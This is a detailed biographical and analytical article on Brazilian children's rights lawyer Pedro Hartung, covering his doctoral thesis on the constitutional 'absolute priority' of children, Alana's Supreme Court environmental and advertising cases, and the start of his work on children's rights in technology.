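# Pedro Hartung: Brazilian children's rights lawyer and Instituto Alana director

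## Legal training, research abroad and posts at Alana

Pedro Affonso Duarte Hartung is a Brazilian children's rights lawyer. He has spent most of his career at Alana, a São Paulo group of organisations that campaigns, goes to court and funds projects on children's behalf, and in March 2026 he was one of its three co-chief executives. He holds a doctorate in law from the University of São Paulo (USP). Much of his writing and argument relies on an article of the Brazilian Constitution that obliges families, society and the State to put children's rights first.

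Hartung, a children's lawyer, comes up in debates on AI law because that article makes no exception for technology, and because Alana has pressed the point on legislators. In June 2022, Moara Oliveira (2022) of Alana sent the institute's submission and five supporting documents to a Senate commission that was gathering views on a legal framework for AI. One of the documents was *Children's rights-by-design*, a brief Hartung had written for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, on how technology companies should use children's data.

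Brazil has since passed the Digital ECA, Law 15.211 of 17 September 2025, which sets duties for digital products and services to protect children. Decree 12.880 of 2026 adds duties for generative AI. According to Alana (2026), providers must make clear that an interaction is synthetic, assess the risks of their algorithms, and guard against manipulation of children's behaviour and harm to their development.

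### The law behind his work

Article 227 of the 1988 Constitution makes it the duty of the family, society and the State to secure children's rights "with absolute priority". These rights include life, health, food, education, leisure, culture, dignity, freedom and life in a family and community. The family, society and the State must also protect children from neglect, discrimination, exploitation, violence, cruelty and oppression. Alana's staff constantly rely on this wording. Renato Godoi, for example, put the full text near the front of his slides when he argued in the Chamber of Deputies for the bill that became the Digital ECA.

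In an interview with the cultural institution Sesc São Paulo (2018), Hartung traced the article to a popular amendment with two million signatures, and to children who went to Congress to lobby Ulysses Guimarães, the president of the constituent assembly. He stressed the word "society" and argued that companies, as part of it, share the duty and that leaving the protection of children to parents alone is unfair. He also cited a Datafolha poll in which more than 81% of Brazilians did not know the article, but more than 94% supported it after pollsters read it out.

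The Estatuto da Criança e do Adolescente (ECA), the 1990 children's statute, sets out those duties in detail. It treats people under 12 as children and those from 12 to 18 as adolescents, whereas the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child uses "child" for everyone under 18. Article 3 of the Convention makes the best interest of the child a primary consideration in decisions that affect a child. The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but has not ratified it, and in 2005 its Supreme Court ruled out executions for crimes committed before the age of 18. Hartung was therefore not quite right when he told Sesc that every country except the United States had signed, and that the reason was that some US states allow the death penalty for adolescents.

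Conanda, the National Council for the Rights of Children and Adolescents, has members from government and civil society and issues resolutions on how these laws apply. Its Resolution 163 of 2014 sets out when advertising to children counts as abusive under Brazil's consumer code. Conanda passed Resolution 245 in April 2024. According to Instituto Alana's *Relatório de Atividades 2024* (2026), it set the first national principles for protecting children online, including privacy, safety, freedom of expression and a duty of care in the design of services.

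### How Alana is organised

"Alana" can refer to any of three bodies. Instituto Alana, a non-profit founded in 1994, runs the children's rights programmes, advocacy and court work. Income from an endowment has supported it since 2013. The Alana Foundation, a family philanthropy started in 2012, invests in research and technology for health, inclusive education and the environment, with a particular interest in Down syndrome. Alana Lab is the entertainment business. The group describes it as a source of financial independence, through investing in companies and helping to run them.

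Ana Lucia Villela founded Alana and is its president. In an interview with XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, Hartung called Alana both "an ecosystem of different organizations" and a "venture philanthropy organization". Alana (2024) reports that in 2022 it gained special consultative status at the UN Economic and Social Council and joined Child Rights Connect, a Geneva coalition of 85 organisations.

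Two of the institute's programmes matter for Hartung's career. Criança e Consumo ("Child and Consumption") has opposed advertising to children since 2006. Prioridade Absoluta ("Absolute Priority") aims to make Article 227 better known and get it enforced.

### Education and research

The fullest account of Hartung's training is in the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Levando os direitos das crianças a sério* ("Taking children's rights seriously") (Hartung, 2019). He thanks friends from Campinas and others who taught him the value of volunteering against child hunger, which he did from age 14 to 24.

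Hartung studied law at USP, where he took part in the Luiz Gama human rights clinic, named after a nineteenth-century abolitionist lawyer. Before law school he had read *O direito da criança ao respeito* ("The child's right to respect"), a book that pairs Dalmo Dallari with Janusz Korczak, the Polish doctor and writer who ran a children's home in the Warsaw ghetto. Dallari later supervised Hartung's doctorate. In the Sesc interview, Hartung credited Korczak with the idea that all children have universal rights, whatever their country or family, and that adults should treat them as citizens.

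Hartung says he first researched children's rights in Germany in 2011 and during his time at the USP law school. He does not name a German institution. His doctorate took more than five years of research, so he began it around 2013, when he was already working at Alana.

In the 2016/17 academic year he was a visiting researcher in Harvard Law School's graduate programme, hosted by Elizabeth Bartholet, a professor of child welfare law there. He also worked alongside the school's Child Advocacy Program. He writes that Bartholet challenged his assumptions on many subjects, but doesn't name them. Short biographies tend to shorten this to "researcher at Harvard", and the 2018 Sesc profile uses the present tense, a year after the stay described in the thesis.

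Hartung spent two more periods abroad before he submitted his thesis in 2019, but the acknowledgements don't date them. He spent some months in Geneva in the legal policy office of the UN human rights office, where Cécile Aptel, its senior legal policy adviser, hosted him. He also spent some months doing research at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg. The German influence shows in the thesis, which takes its theory of constitutional rights from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy.

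USP awarded Hartung the doctorate in 2019, in the field of public law that Brazilian universities call "law of the State". In the 522-page thesis, he argues that absolute priority is a fundamental right that binds every institution of the State, including the courts. He published a book based on the thesis in 2022.

### From programme coordinator to co-chief executive

Hartung says in the acknowledgements that he had spent almost 12 years at Alana, so he must have arrived in about 2007. That was near the start of the institute's legal work. Criança e Consumo had begun a year earlier, and Alana's *Crianças e adolescentes primeiro* (2026), a book on how the Digital ECA came about, dates the institute's first formal action on the online world to 2007. He told XPRIZE that he had researched and campaigned for children's rights since the start of law school and brought that interest to Alana.

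His work there in the first decade is less well documented than his later work. By September 2018 he was coordinator of Prioridade Absoluta. A year later he gave a presentation to the National Council of Justice, the body that oversees Brazil's courts, and the title slide of *A importância da participação da sociedade civil* (Hartung, 2019) lists him as coordinator of both Prioridade Absoluta and Criança e Consumo. By November 2021 he was director of policies and children's rights, according to a staff list at the front of Ana Frazão's *Dever geral de cuidado das plataformas diante de crianças e adolescentes* (2021), a legal opinion Alana commissioned on the duties of online platforms. The same list names Isabella Henriques as executive director of the institute, Marcos Nisti as chief executive of Alana as a whole, and Maria Mello as the new coordinator of Criança e Consumo.

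At some point in those years he also sat on Conanda. He told Sesc that he was a councillor "at that time", referring to Resolution 163 in 2014, and the thesis lists Conanda among the institutions he had belonged to. Neither source gives the dates of his term, so 2014 is the only reasonably secure year. His seat was separate from Alana's. The institute's 2024 report describes Alana as a council member that year, long after Hartung had begun to speak of his own membership in the past tense.

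Sources disagree on his titles after 2021. XPRIZE calls him CEO of Alana. In January 2025, Luiz Claudio Ferreira (2025) still described him as director of policies and children's rights in *Internet virou campo minado para crianças e jovens, diz especialista*, a story for the public news agency Agência Brasil. A few months later, Rio2C's *Pedro Hartung*, a speaker page for a creative-industries conference in Rio de Janeiro, listed him as "CEO, Alana Foundation" in the heading and "CEO at Alana" in the text below. The organization's website for COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025, also calls him Alana's CEO. But CPDP's *Isabella Henriques*, an undated speaker page from a data-protection conference, gives that title to Henriques.

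Alana's March 2026 book clears up most of this. Its credits list Flavia Doria, Isabella Henriques and Pedro Hartung as co-CEOs, Villela as president and Nisti as vice-president, but Henriques signs the foreword as "CEO do Alana". Alana itself therefore shortens "co-CEO" to "CEO", so a page that calls Hartung CEO does not contradict one that calls Henriques CEO.

It is less clear when he took the post. The XPRIZE interview is undated, but it took place before the finals of a rainforest competition held in the Brazilian Amazon in July 2024. If the title on the page is as old as the interview, either Agência Brasil was using an outdated title six months later or Hartung kept his directorship for a while alongside the new job. It is also unclear whether he has ever run the Alana Foundation as a separate post, since the 2026 credits concern the group and no other source supports the Rio2C heading.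 The credits date from March 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the three still share the job in December.

Hartung's work at Alana extends well beyond law. He spoke for Alana as sponsor of the XPRIZE Rainforest competition, in which teams built drones, robots and genetic methods to map the species in a forest. He said he had come to Alana for children's rights and discovered nature there, which he called "maybe the mother of all causes". At COP30 in Belém, he spoke on one panel about how disasters worsen violence against children and on another about schooling as a condition of any green transition.

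Henriques's field overlaps with Hartung's, so readers could confuse their work. She is also a lawyer with a doctorate, and she wrote a separate book on children's fundamental rights in the digital environment. According to the CPDP page, she sits on the national data protection council attached to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, and is doing postdoctoral research in Cologne on children's rights and the governance of AI.

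The Rio2C page lists Hartung's positions outside Alana. As of 2025, he taught a course on social transformations in international relations at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution. He also sat on two advisory boards on children and technology, one for UNICEF's work on data governance for children and the other for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that the London School of Economics runs with the British charity 5Rights.

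## What "absolute priority" means in his doctoral thesis

Article 227 gives children "absolute priority", but Brazilian law has not settled how judges should apply the phrase. Hartung starts his thesis from this problem, arguing that courts and lawyers share no systematic account of the child's status in public law and so overlook rights the Constitution already grants. His title echoes *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), in which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules from principles. Much of the thesis relies on that distinction.

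Legal scholars had done little to define "absolute priority". José Afonso da Silva's textbook on constitutional law devotes a few paragraphs to children and does not mention the phrase. Commentators on the ECA do discuss it, but usually as a general instruction to put children first.

A different problem with the best interest of the child is that judges use it constantly and to very different ends. The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, has usually relied on it to leave a child with a family that adopted illegally, but in some cases to move the child to an institution or another family. Hartung sees this as a sign of how much discretion the standard leaves. The judges did give reasons, though. In one case, the reason was that the child had spent only two months with the first family.

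Hartung defended the thesis before five examiners, including his supervisor, Dallari, and two scholars whose work he cites, Flávia Piovesan and Calixto Salomão Filho. USP withheld part of the text until September 2022. Thomson Reuters Brasil published the book version that year. It has the same five chapters, from the history of children in Brazilian law to a method for deciding family cases.

### Rules, principles and the four positions

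Robert Alexy, the German theorist Hartung follows, divides legal norms into rules and principles. A rule is a definitive command. If it is valid and applies to the facts, people must do exactly what it requires. The ECA, for example, makes vaccination compulsory for children when the health authorities recommend it. A principle requires people to achieve something as far as the facts and the rest of the law allow. Two principles can conflict without either being invalid, and a judge then has to decide which prevails in that case.

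Alexy treats constitutional rights mainly as principles. To test a limit on a right, he asks whether the measure achieves its aim and whether a milder measure could achieve it as well. If the limit passes both tests, he asks whether the gain to one right is worth the loss to the other. Only this last question involves weighing, and the answer depends partly on a right's "abstract weight", meaning its importance before anyone looks at the facts.

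If judges may weigh every constitutional right, any of them can be outweighed. Yet Brazil's constituent assembly described the priority of children's rights as "absolute", a word it applied to no other fundamental right. Hartung therefore compares four positions on whether a right can be absolute.

Absolutists think some rights can be absolute. The philosopher Alan Gewirth defines an absolute right as one that nothing can override in any circumstances, and the legal scholar Grégoire Webber objects that if rights are weighed, even torture cannot be categorically ruled out. Absolutists often define such rights narrowly to keep them manageable. Hartung answers with an argument from Virgílio Afonso da Silva, the constitutional scholar who translated Alexy into Portuguese. The argument is that a judge who declares in advance that some conduct falls outside a right restricts that right without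 having to justify it, so it is better to define the right broadly and make whoever limits it give reasons.

Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, at the other end, defend a pure theory of principles. They hold that judges can weigh every right, and that the ban on torture gives only an "impression of absoluteness" because its weight is so great that it almost always prevails. Hartung's main objection, which comes from Alexy himself, is that turning everything into weighing means not taking the written constitution seriously. Critics add that the theory gives too much power to whoever sets the weights. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former German constitutional judge, warned that it could make the court master of the constitution.

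Under the exceptionalist position, which Hartung associates with Kai Möller, judges may weigh a right only if the constitution's text provides for limits on it. If there is no such clause, as with human dignity in the German constitution, the right is a rule and they may not weigh it. Alexy replies that Germany's Constitutional Court sometimes does such weighing in dignity cases, because someone has to decide what counts as degrading treatment.

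Hartung adopts Alexy's own solution, the "dual aspect". The German constitution contains both a dignity rule and a dignity principle, and only the rule is absolute. Judges may have to weigh the principle against others to work out what violates dignity, but once they have done so, the rule allows no exceptions.

Other German scholars dispute this. Nils Teifke thinks there is just one dignity norm, a principle with a very high weight. Martin Borowski argues that the supposed rule has no content of its own, since the constitution never spells out what it forbids. Hartung has a good answer to Borowski, at least for Brazil: legislators and courts have already spelled out much of what absolute priority requires. Article 4 of the ECA lists four things:

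- first claim to protection and help in any circumstances;
- precedence in public services;
- preference in the making and carrying out of social policy;
- a privileged share of public money for protecting children and young people.

He traces the first item to the custom of putting women and children into the lifeboats first. He also cites a 2012 study of 18 shipwrecks that found "every man for himself" was closer to what usually happened.

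### A rule with a principle behind it

Hartung concludes that absolute priority is a definitive rule and also, less often, a principle of high abstract weight. A judge should first look for an answer in the rules of the Constitution, statutes and precedents. If they don't settle the case, the judge asks whether the proposed measure works and whether a milder one would do. The judge weighs the competing principles only as a last resort. Even then, the child's right starts with a very high weight, so overriding it requires correspondingly strong reasons.

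The outcome should then become a new rule for similar cases, so judges have less to weigh next time. In a footnote, Hartung compares this with reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which the results of earlier decisions improve later ones.

Hartung gives several grounds for putting children first even though the law is supposed to treat everyone equally. They include the popular campaign behind Article 227, international declarations, children's dependence on adults and the greater harm that crises do them. He also cites the economist James Heckman, who found that spending on disadvantaged young children pays for itself through better health, less crime and higher productivity. Hartung calls the priority a political choice by the Brazilian community and doesn't claim that these grounds prove it. In his account, the constituent assembly weighed the matter itself and wrote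 the priority into law.

Hartung tests the rule with a hypothetical case in which contaminated water poisons a whole city. Under the rule, children get treatment first. But one adult in the hospital queue has swallowed more of the water and is in greater danger, and Hartung would treat that adult first because the children can safely wait.

He supports this with Alexy's weight formula. In its simplest version, the formula multiplies how badly each right would suffer (I) by its abstract weight (W) and compares the results:

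(I of child × W of child) ÷ (I of adult × W of adult)

If the answer is above 1, the child goes first. Hartung rates both delays as serious, but the adult's as more serious, and concludes that the adult goes first. But he gives no value for W. Suppose the harm to the adult counts as 4 and the harm to the child as 2. The adult goes first if the two rights weigh the same, but the child goes first if the child's right weighs three times as much. So the result depends on how high a "very high" abstract weight is.

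The example also makes it hard to call the right absolute. By Gewirth's definition it isn't, because an adult's claim overrode it. Even the rule turned out to have an exception. Hartung describes the right as "absolute prima facie", meaning that it holds until a strong enough reason defeats it, and Alexy also accepts that very strong reasons can displace a rule. Klatt and Meister could agree with nearly all of that. Hartung differs from them mainly in procedure, because he makes judges work through the rules first and explain themselves if they go further.

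In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the ban on torture was just as absolute in deportation cases. Britain wanted to deport a Sikh separatist to India, and the court refused to weigh the risk that he would be tortured there against national security. Klatt and Meister say weighing would have produced the same result with better reasons. Hartung thinks the court reasoned well enough from treaties and its own earlier rulings. He also points out that the real uncertainty was whether India would torture the man, which neither method could settle.

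### What a "second-order reason" is

Hartung also calls absolute priority a "second-order reason", a term from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An ordinary reason counts for or against doing something, while a second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on ordinary reasons.

In an eviction, the owner's property rights and a court order are ordinary reasons for the police to clear the land. In Hartung's account, absolute priority is a reason for the police not to act on those reasons yet. Social services must first find suitable support and housing for the children and their families. The owner's claim remains valid in the meantime.

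Hartung uses "second-order reason" more loosely than Raz does. For Raz, a second-order reason can exclude an ordinary reason altogether, however strong the ordinary reason is. Hartung mostly means a reason of higher rank, which fits better with a right that can occasionally be overridden.

### Finding a child's best interest

A judge who puts a child first must still decide what would be good for that child. Hartung regards this as the harder question and devotes his last chapter to it, using cases in which the State suspends or removes parental authority (parents' legal powers and duties over their children).

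The law in these cases is vague. Under the Civil Code, parents can lose their authority for punishing a child "immoderately" or for acts against "morals and good customs". The ECA provides for protective measures when parents fail in their duties, but doesn't say exactly what counts as ill-treatment. Fabrícia Alcantara Mondin, a judge in the state of Santa Catarina who wrote a book on such decisions, found that they were often based more on intuition, fear or caution than on legal norms.

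Elsewhere in the thesis, Hartung mentions that some officials treat parents' drug dependence as neglect in itself, and therefore as grounds for intervention. His model would apply to such a family roughly as follows.

The judge first defines the problem and collects the relevant norms. Here these include the child's rights to family life and to protection from neglect, parts of the Civil Code and the ECA, and earlier rulings. The judge then applies any rule that already gives an answer, by stating the rule, defining its terms, comparing them with the facts and drawing a conclusion. If the parent also hits the child, for instance, the judge doesn't need to weigh whether that is acceptable, because the ECA forbids physical punishment. But a rule against neglect decides little until someone defines neglect, and drug dependence alone may or may not qualify.

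If no rule settles the case, the judge turns to Alexy's three questions. The first is whether removal would protect this child. The second is whether treatment and support for the parent would protect the child just as well without breaking up the family. If they would, removal fails the test and the judge doesn't need to weigh anything. If they wouldn't, the judge moves to the third question and weighs the child's safety against the child's right to grow up in the family.

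Both of those rights belong to the child, which is the model's most distinctive feature. Hartung wants judges to weigh only the child's own competing rights and interests. He argues that custody disputes too often treat the child as something for adults to divide, and that a compromise between the parents may suit both of them but harm the child. The drawback is that a parent's own wish to keep the child counts only so far as the child has an interest in staying.

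Hartung gives the task of setting the weights to a "plural community of interpreters", which includes the child and the family as well as the judge. He takes the idea from Peter Häberle, a German jurist who argued that constitutional interpretation belongs to all citizens as well as to judges. He also draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources and concluded that the people affected should help make the rules. If a child's interests conflict with those of the parents, the child should have an independent representative.

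Hartung accepts that no formula can set the weights, so he wants the people affected to debate them openly and reach as much agreement as they can. That should bring in facts a judge would miss, and it makes it harder to pass off a personal view as the child's best interest. But it can't guarantee an answer. A psychologist, a grandmother and a twelve-year-old may rank safety and family life quite differently, and the court has to issue an order even if they never agree.

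### Duties of families and companies

Constitutional rights traditionally protect people against the State. Whether they also bind private parties is a long-running dispute, and Virgílio Afonso da Silva seems to think that no article of Brazil's Constitution expressly says they do. Hartung replies that Article 227 does, since it names families and society as well as the State. He counts companies, schools, hospitals and associations as part of society. All of them must avoid violating children's rights and must also actively protect them.

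He connects this with a "right to solidarity", his own addition to the usual list of functions of constitutional rights. While most rights set one party's claim against another's, solidarity gives everyone a common goal, so adults owe something to other people's children as well as their own.

How the duty works depends on whether legislators have acted. If they have, the constitutional right takes effect through their statute, which lawyers call an indirect effect. For example, the consumer code forbids advertising that exploits a child's lack of judgement, and other laws ban child labour. In these areas legislators have already balanced private freedom against the protection of children. If they have done nothing, or too little, Hartung argues that Article 227 can apply directly. He suggests this for private schools that stop pupils wearing symbols of Afro-Brazilian religions, manufacturers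 whose lorries pollute more in Brazil than the same models do abroad, and digital platforms that host child abuse images or videos in which children work as performers.

Direct effect threatens private freedom, since almost any decision by a parent or a firm might touch on some right. Silva would ask how unequal the parties are and protect private choice less when one of them has little real autonomy. He doesn't think courts can presume a lack of autonomy from a difference in means. Hartung thinks they can presume it when one party is a child, because children are still developing and depend on others. The imbalance is even greater when the other party is a company, which has far more ways to influence and pressure children.

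International law offers him some support. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said in 2013 that all businesses must meet their responsibilities towards children. But the German scholar Friederike Wapler thinks the Convention directly binds only those private parties that provide social services. Hartung answers that the Brazilian text goes further than the Convention. He also cites a ruling in which the Superior Court of Justice accepted that the authorities could fine a hotel for lodging an unaccompanied adolescent. The hotel had broken a specific provision of the ECA, however, so the ruling leaves open whether Article 227 binds companies on its own.

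Direct effect also brings back the problem Hartung set out to solve. Without a statute, a judge who applies Article 227 to a company has to decide what the company should have done, and two judges may decide differently. His method needs clear, specific rules, and he says Congress has to write them better.

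## Using Article 227 in courts and public policy

While finishing his thesis, Hartung coordinated Prioridade Absoluta, which Alana had started in about 2013 to get governments and courts to act on Article 227. In September 2018 he told Sesc São Paulo that public authorities were acting against the Constitution, citing Constitutional Amendment 95, which capped public spending. He argued that limits on health and education spending would hurt children first, although the law entitles them to a privileged share of public money.

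In the same interview, he mentioned a coalition against violence that included Alana. He said "we" had recently got Brazil to commit internationally to the UN target of ending abuse, trafficking and violence against children, but this wording leaves his own role unclear. Alana has continued this kind of lobbying. For the 2024 municipal elections, it and more than 450 other organisations gave candidates guidelines on 22 topics and asked them to build Article 227 into city budgets.

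### How Alana gets into the Supreme Court

Hartung told the Child Rights International Network (CRIN) in an undated interview that strategic litigation, especially in the Supreme Court, was the main tool Alana was using. Strategic litigation means choosing cases that can enforce existing law, draw attention to a problem, or, even if lost, show that a law needs changing.

The Supreme Court can review laws and government conduct without an injured person bringing a suit. An ADI challenges a law or regulation, and an ADO challenges a failure to act. An ADPF covers breaches of the Constitution's fundamental precepts by public authorities when no other action would work. Only those on a short list in the Constitution can file these actions. The list includes political parties with seats in Congress but not organisations like Alana, which must find a party willing to file or ask to join a case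 as an amicus.

The justice in charge of a case has discretion over whether to admit an amicus, and considers whether the matter is important enough and whether the applicant represents the interests at stake. Justice Rosa Weber applied this test to Alana in October 2020, in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 59 Distrito Federal* (2020). She wrote that amici bring new arguments and technical data and give the court's decisions more democratic support. She admitted Alana because of its work on children's rights and the climate, and allowed it to submit information and written arguments and to speak at the hearing.

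### The Amazon deforestation case

Hartung gave CRIN the example of a case about Amazon deforestation that Alana had worked on with environmental groups. The case concerned forests and Indigenous lands, and Alana's task was to broaden it to include children throughout Brazil, not just those who live in the forest. Its argument began with the effect of deforestation and fires on the air that children breathe across the country. Because the government was not meeting its own air quality standards, Alana could ask the court to hold it to an existing policy.

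He didn't name the case, but ADPF 760 fits best. The Partido Socialista Brasileiro (2020) and six other parties filed it on 11 November 2020. According to Greenpeace (2020), ten civil society groups, including Alana, led its development. The Climate Litigation Database's *PSB et al. v. Brazil (on deforestation and human rights)* adds that the groups compiled the evidence and recruited the parties because they couldn't file the case themselves. Hartung signed the petition as one of five lawyers for Alana, along with Isabella Henriques, Thaís Dantas, Angela Barbarulo and Danilo Farias.

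The case was about the PPCDAm, the federal plan against deforestation in the Amazon. Annual clearing had fallen from 27,772 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,571 in 2012, which the parties credited to the plan. They said the government had abandoned it in 2019, when clearing rose by 34% to 10,129 square kilometres. They wanted the court to order the government to carry out the plan and cut annual clearing to 3,925 square kilometres by 2021.

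In the petition's section on absolute priority, the lawyers argued that Article 227 requires the State to make policies for children and to consider how carrying out or dropping other policies affects them. This second duty allows a children's organisation to take part in a case about forests. In the section on how climate change affects children, the lawyers noted that children up to 12 breathe about twice as fast as adults and so take in proportionately more pollution, and that smoke in late pregnancy raises the risk of premature birth and low birth weight.

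The one difference from Hartung's account is that these sections rely on medical evidence about smoke and cite no air quality standard that the government had broken. Alana may have cited one elsewhere in the litigation, or Hartung may have conflated this case with ADI 6148, which was about the standards themselves. The match with ADPF 760 is therefore likely but not certain.

Justice Cármen Lúcia admitted Alana and the nine other groups on 24 November 2020, in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Medida Cautelar na Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 760 Distrito Federal* (2020). She gave the president, the environment minister and the agencies five days to respond.

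The Attorney General objected that an ADPF can't be used to tell the executive how to manage deforestation. This is a form of the usual complaint that such cases let judges make policy that voters should control. The parties had anticipated the objection. They said they wanted only the execution of a plan the State had already adopted, and they cited earlier rulings in which the court had ordered governments to protect the environment in exceptional situations. This answer is fairly strong where a plan exists, but it would not help if a government had lawfully repealed the plan.

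In April 2022 Cármen Lúcia voted to declare an "unconstitutional state of affairs" and give the government 60 days to present a plan. Justice André Mendonça then asked for more time, which halted the judgment. The court partly upheld the claims in early 2024 (the Climate Litigation Database gives both 13 March and 3 April). It refused to make the declaration, but found structural flaws in the protection of the Amazon. It ordered the government to carry out the PPCDAm, strengthen the environmental and Indigenous agencies and report openly on the results. A new government had already revived the PPCDAm.

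It is hard to tell how much the argument about children contributed. Cármen Lúcia's 2020 order lists children's rights among the rights at stake, but according to the database's summary, the final orders concern the plan and the agencies.

### The two funds and the air standards

Hartung also told CRIN that Alana had used Article 227 to stop the abolition of two "very strong" funds, one for protecting the Amazon and one for dealing with climate change. He again did not name the cases, but two Supreme Court rulings from 2022 match his description.

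ADO 59 concerned the Amazon Fund, which pays for conservation projects. From 2019 the government dissolved the fund's committees and left R$1.5 billion unused. In November 2022 the court voted ten to one to order the government to restart the fund within 60 days. Weber had admitted Alana to this case, and a case document from the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2021) lists Hartung among Alana's four lawyers.

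In July 2022, a majority of the court in ADPF 708 barred the government from withholding the Climate Fund's revenue. Alana's part in this case is doubtful. Instituto Alana's *Protecting nature and children* (2022) describes the ruling but lists the institute as amicus only in ADPF 760, ADO 59 and ADI 6148. Hartung's claim is therefore well supported for the Amazon Fund but unconfirmed for the Climate Fund. Political parties brought the Amazon Fund case and several other organisations joined it, so even there "prevent" gives Alana more credit than anyone can verify.

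ADI 6148 challenged Brazil's air quality standards, set in 2018 by the national environment council, as "vague and permissive". In 2022 the court let them stand but told the council to tighten them within two years, or the World Health Organization's standards would apply. The case shows a weakness in the argument Hartung described to CRIN. An existing standard is convenient to enforce, but a government can comply with a lax one while children still breathe bad air.

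Alana credits all three cases to its Criança e Natureza ("Child and Nature") programme. Barbarulo, who coordinated the programme's climate justice work, spoke for the institute in court. Hartung's documented role is as one of the lawyers.

### Mothers in prison

Habeas corpus is a request to a court to end unlawful detention, usually on behalf of a named person. In February 2018, the Supreme Court granted one for a whole group. Four of the five justices on the panel ruled that women awaiting trial should move to house arrest if they were pregnant, had just given birth, or had children up to 12 or children with disabilities, Brasil de Fato reported. The ruling, HC 143.641, allows exceptions.

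The ruling clearly applies the idea behind Article 227, since the mothers' detention was also harming their children. Justice Ricardo Lewandowski pointed out that prisons lacked nurseries and space for pregnant women. The ruling also covered adolescent girls in youth detention. Henriques (2019) called their cases a "double priority" because a detained girl who is pregnant or a mother has a claim to special protection herself.

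Hartung is one of many contributors to *Pela liberdade* (Sánchez, Schwan and colleagues, 2019), a book about the case that Alana produced with a human rights lawyers' collective. Alana also monitored compliance in youth detention until at least July 2019, according to Henriques. The collective habeas corpus that Hartung mentions in the acknowledgements of his thesis is probably this one, given the dates. But he may mean a second one that Alana also took an interest in, on overcrowded youth detention, which *Pela dignidade* (Santos, Souza and colleagues, 2022) describes.

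A report for the National Council of Justice (CNJ) cites the first book and treats the case as a landmark in access to justice because so many organisations took part as amici. It argues that this participation helps answer the criticism that such lawsuits are undemocratic. It helps somewhat, but amici, like judges, are not elected.

### Advertising to children

Hartung told CRIN that one of his two main goals was to hold companies to account. He accused Mercedes and Volkswagen of lobbying against the Euro 6 emissions standard for heavy vehicles in Brazil after following it in Europe for more than a decade. But the Amazon cases were all directed at the State. In its work on companies, Alana has the longest experience with advertising.

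Conanda's Resolution 163 of 2014 is more detailed than the consumer code's ban on exploiting a child's lack of judgement. It defines marketing as abusive if it is directed at a child and intended to persuade the child to consume a product or service, and it lists typical techniques. Two of Hartung's colleagues set out the wording in *Internet Crianças e Desinformação*, a slide presentation for the Senate. Hartung was on the council at the time, but he did not tell Sesc whether he had helped draft the resolution.

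Associations of advertisers, agencies and broadcasters replied that only Congress could legislate on commercial advertising. Their argument has a textual basis, since the Constitution reserves the subject for federal legislation and Conanda is not a legislature. Hartung answers that the resolution only specifies what "abusive" means in the consumer code. The dispute was still going on in 2020, when Frazão wrote a legal opinion for Alana that includes a section on whether the resolution is constitutional.

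Who is right depends largely on whether all advertising aimed at children exploits their lack of judgement. If it does, the resolution only clarifies the code. Hartung thinks all such advertising is exploitative, because children can't tell an advertisement from a programme and don't understand that it is meant to persuade them. That is easier to accept for a four-year-old than for an eleven-year-old, and the resolution covers both. He wants the advertising to be redirected to parents, not abolished.

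The Superior Court of Justice has decided two leading cases. In March 2016 it ruled against the maker of Bauducco biscuits over a 2007 promotion in which children could get a Shrek watch by buying five packets and paying extra. The court found the promotion abusive both because it marketed food to children and because it tied the sale of one product to another. In April 2017 the court restored a consumer agency's fine on Sadia, a meat company that had offered mascots of the 2007 Pan American Games in exchange for stamps from its products.

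Alana's Criança e Consumo programme had complained to the authorities about both promotions, and the institute took part in the Bauducco case as an amicus. Hartung has no documented role in either case. He told Sesc that the court had been declaring advertising to under-12s abusive, and credited complaints from several organisations, including Alana. His description is slightly broader than the two rulings, which were about food. The rulings were based on the consumer code and concerned promotions that ran seven years before Resolution 163. They therefore support Alana's reading of the code but don't settle whether the resolution is binding.

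### Slow courts and children who cannot sue

Hartung named delay as the main barrier. He told CRIN that a case in Brazil can take more than five or even ten years, which is too long when a forest has been damaged. The Bauducco ruling came about nine years after the promotion. The Supreme Court was faster in ADPF 760, but its judgment came more than two years after the 2021 deadline the parties had proposed for cutting deforestation.

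Hartung responded by looking for other ways to hold governments and companies to account. One is to complain to the authorities instead of suing. Alana's 2024 complaint about child influencers who advertised online casinos led three public bodies to act. But Hartung also said that politics made administrative cases very difficult under the government of the time. Another way is to share work through groups such as Laclima, a Latin American network that Alana belongs to, which had just published a collection of climate lawsuits for others to borrow from.

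The other barrier he described is that children can't sue in their own name, because Brazilian law requires a family member to represent them. Children in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom usually sue through an adult too, so the contrast he drew with those countries is less sharp than he suggested. An ordinary adult couldn't have filed the Supreme Court actions Alana joined, either.

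Alana tries to get children's views into the case file instead. Hartung said it uses focus groups and works with journalists and with teachers who get children to draw or make sculptures. Barbarulo told the Supreme Court justices that Alana had given them more than 400 drawings and letters, and that the children were "unanimous" in asking for nature to be cared for. The institute has also contributed to work on access to justice by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, and has asked for children to speak directly to the committee's experts.

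Drawings can show a judge that children care about a case. But adults decide what to ask the children and how to present the answers, and a child who disagrees with Alana's lawyers can't dismiss them or appeal.

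## From children's rights law to data, platforms and AI

Most lawsuits start after the harm has happened, and Hartung had found Brazilian courts slow. Product designers can act much earlier. In *The children's rights-by-design standard for data use by tech companies*, a brief that UNICEF published in November 2020, Hartung called on technology companies to build children's rights into their products from the start, a standard he named children's rights by design.

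Alana had worked on internet issues well before that. In 2007 prosecutors in São Paulo asked it for help with an inquiry into Habbo Hotel, an online world where users paid real money for virtual items. The site was for teenagers over 13, but much younger children used it. Alana says it warned of compulsive use, missing age checks, insecure personal data and violent or unsuitable content. All four came up again in the debate over the Digital ECA 18 years later. Hartung joined Alana at about the time of the inquiry, but whether he took part in it is undocumented.

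### Why parental consent is not enough

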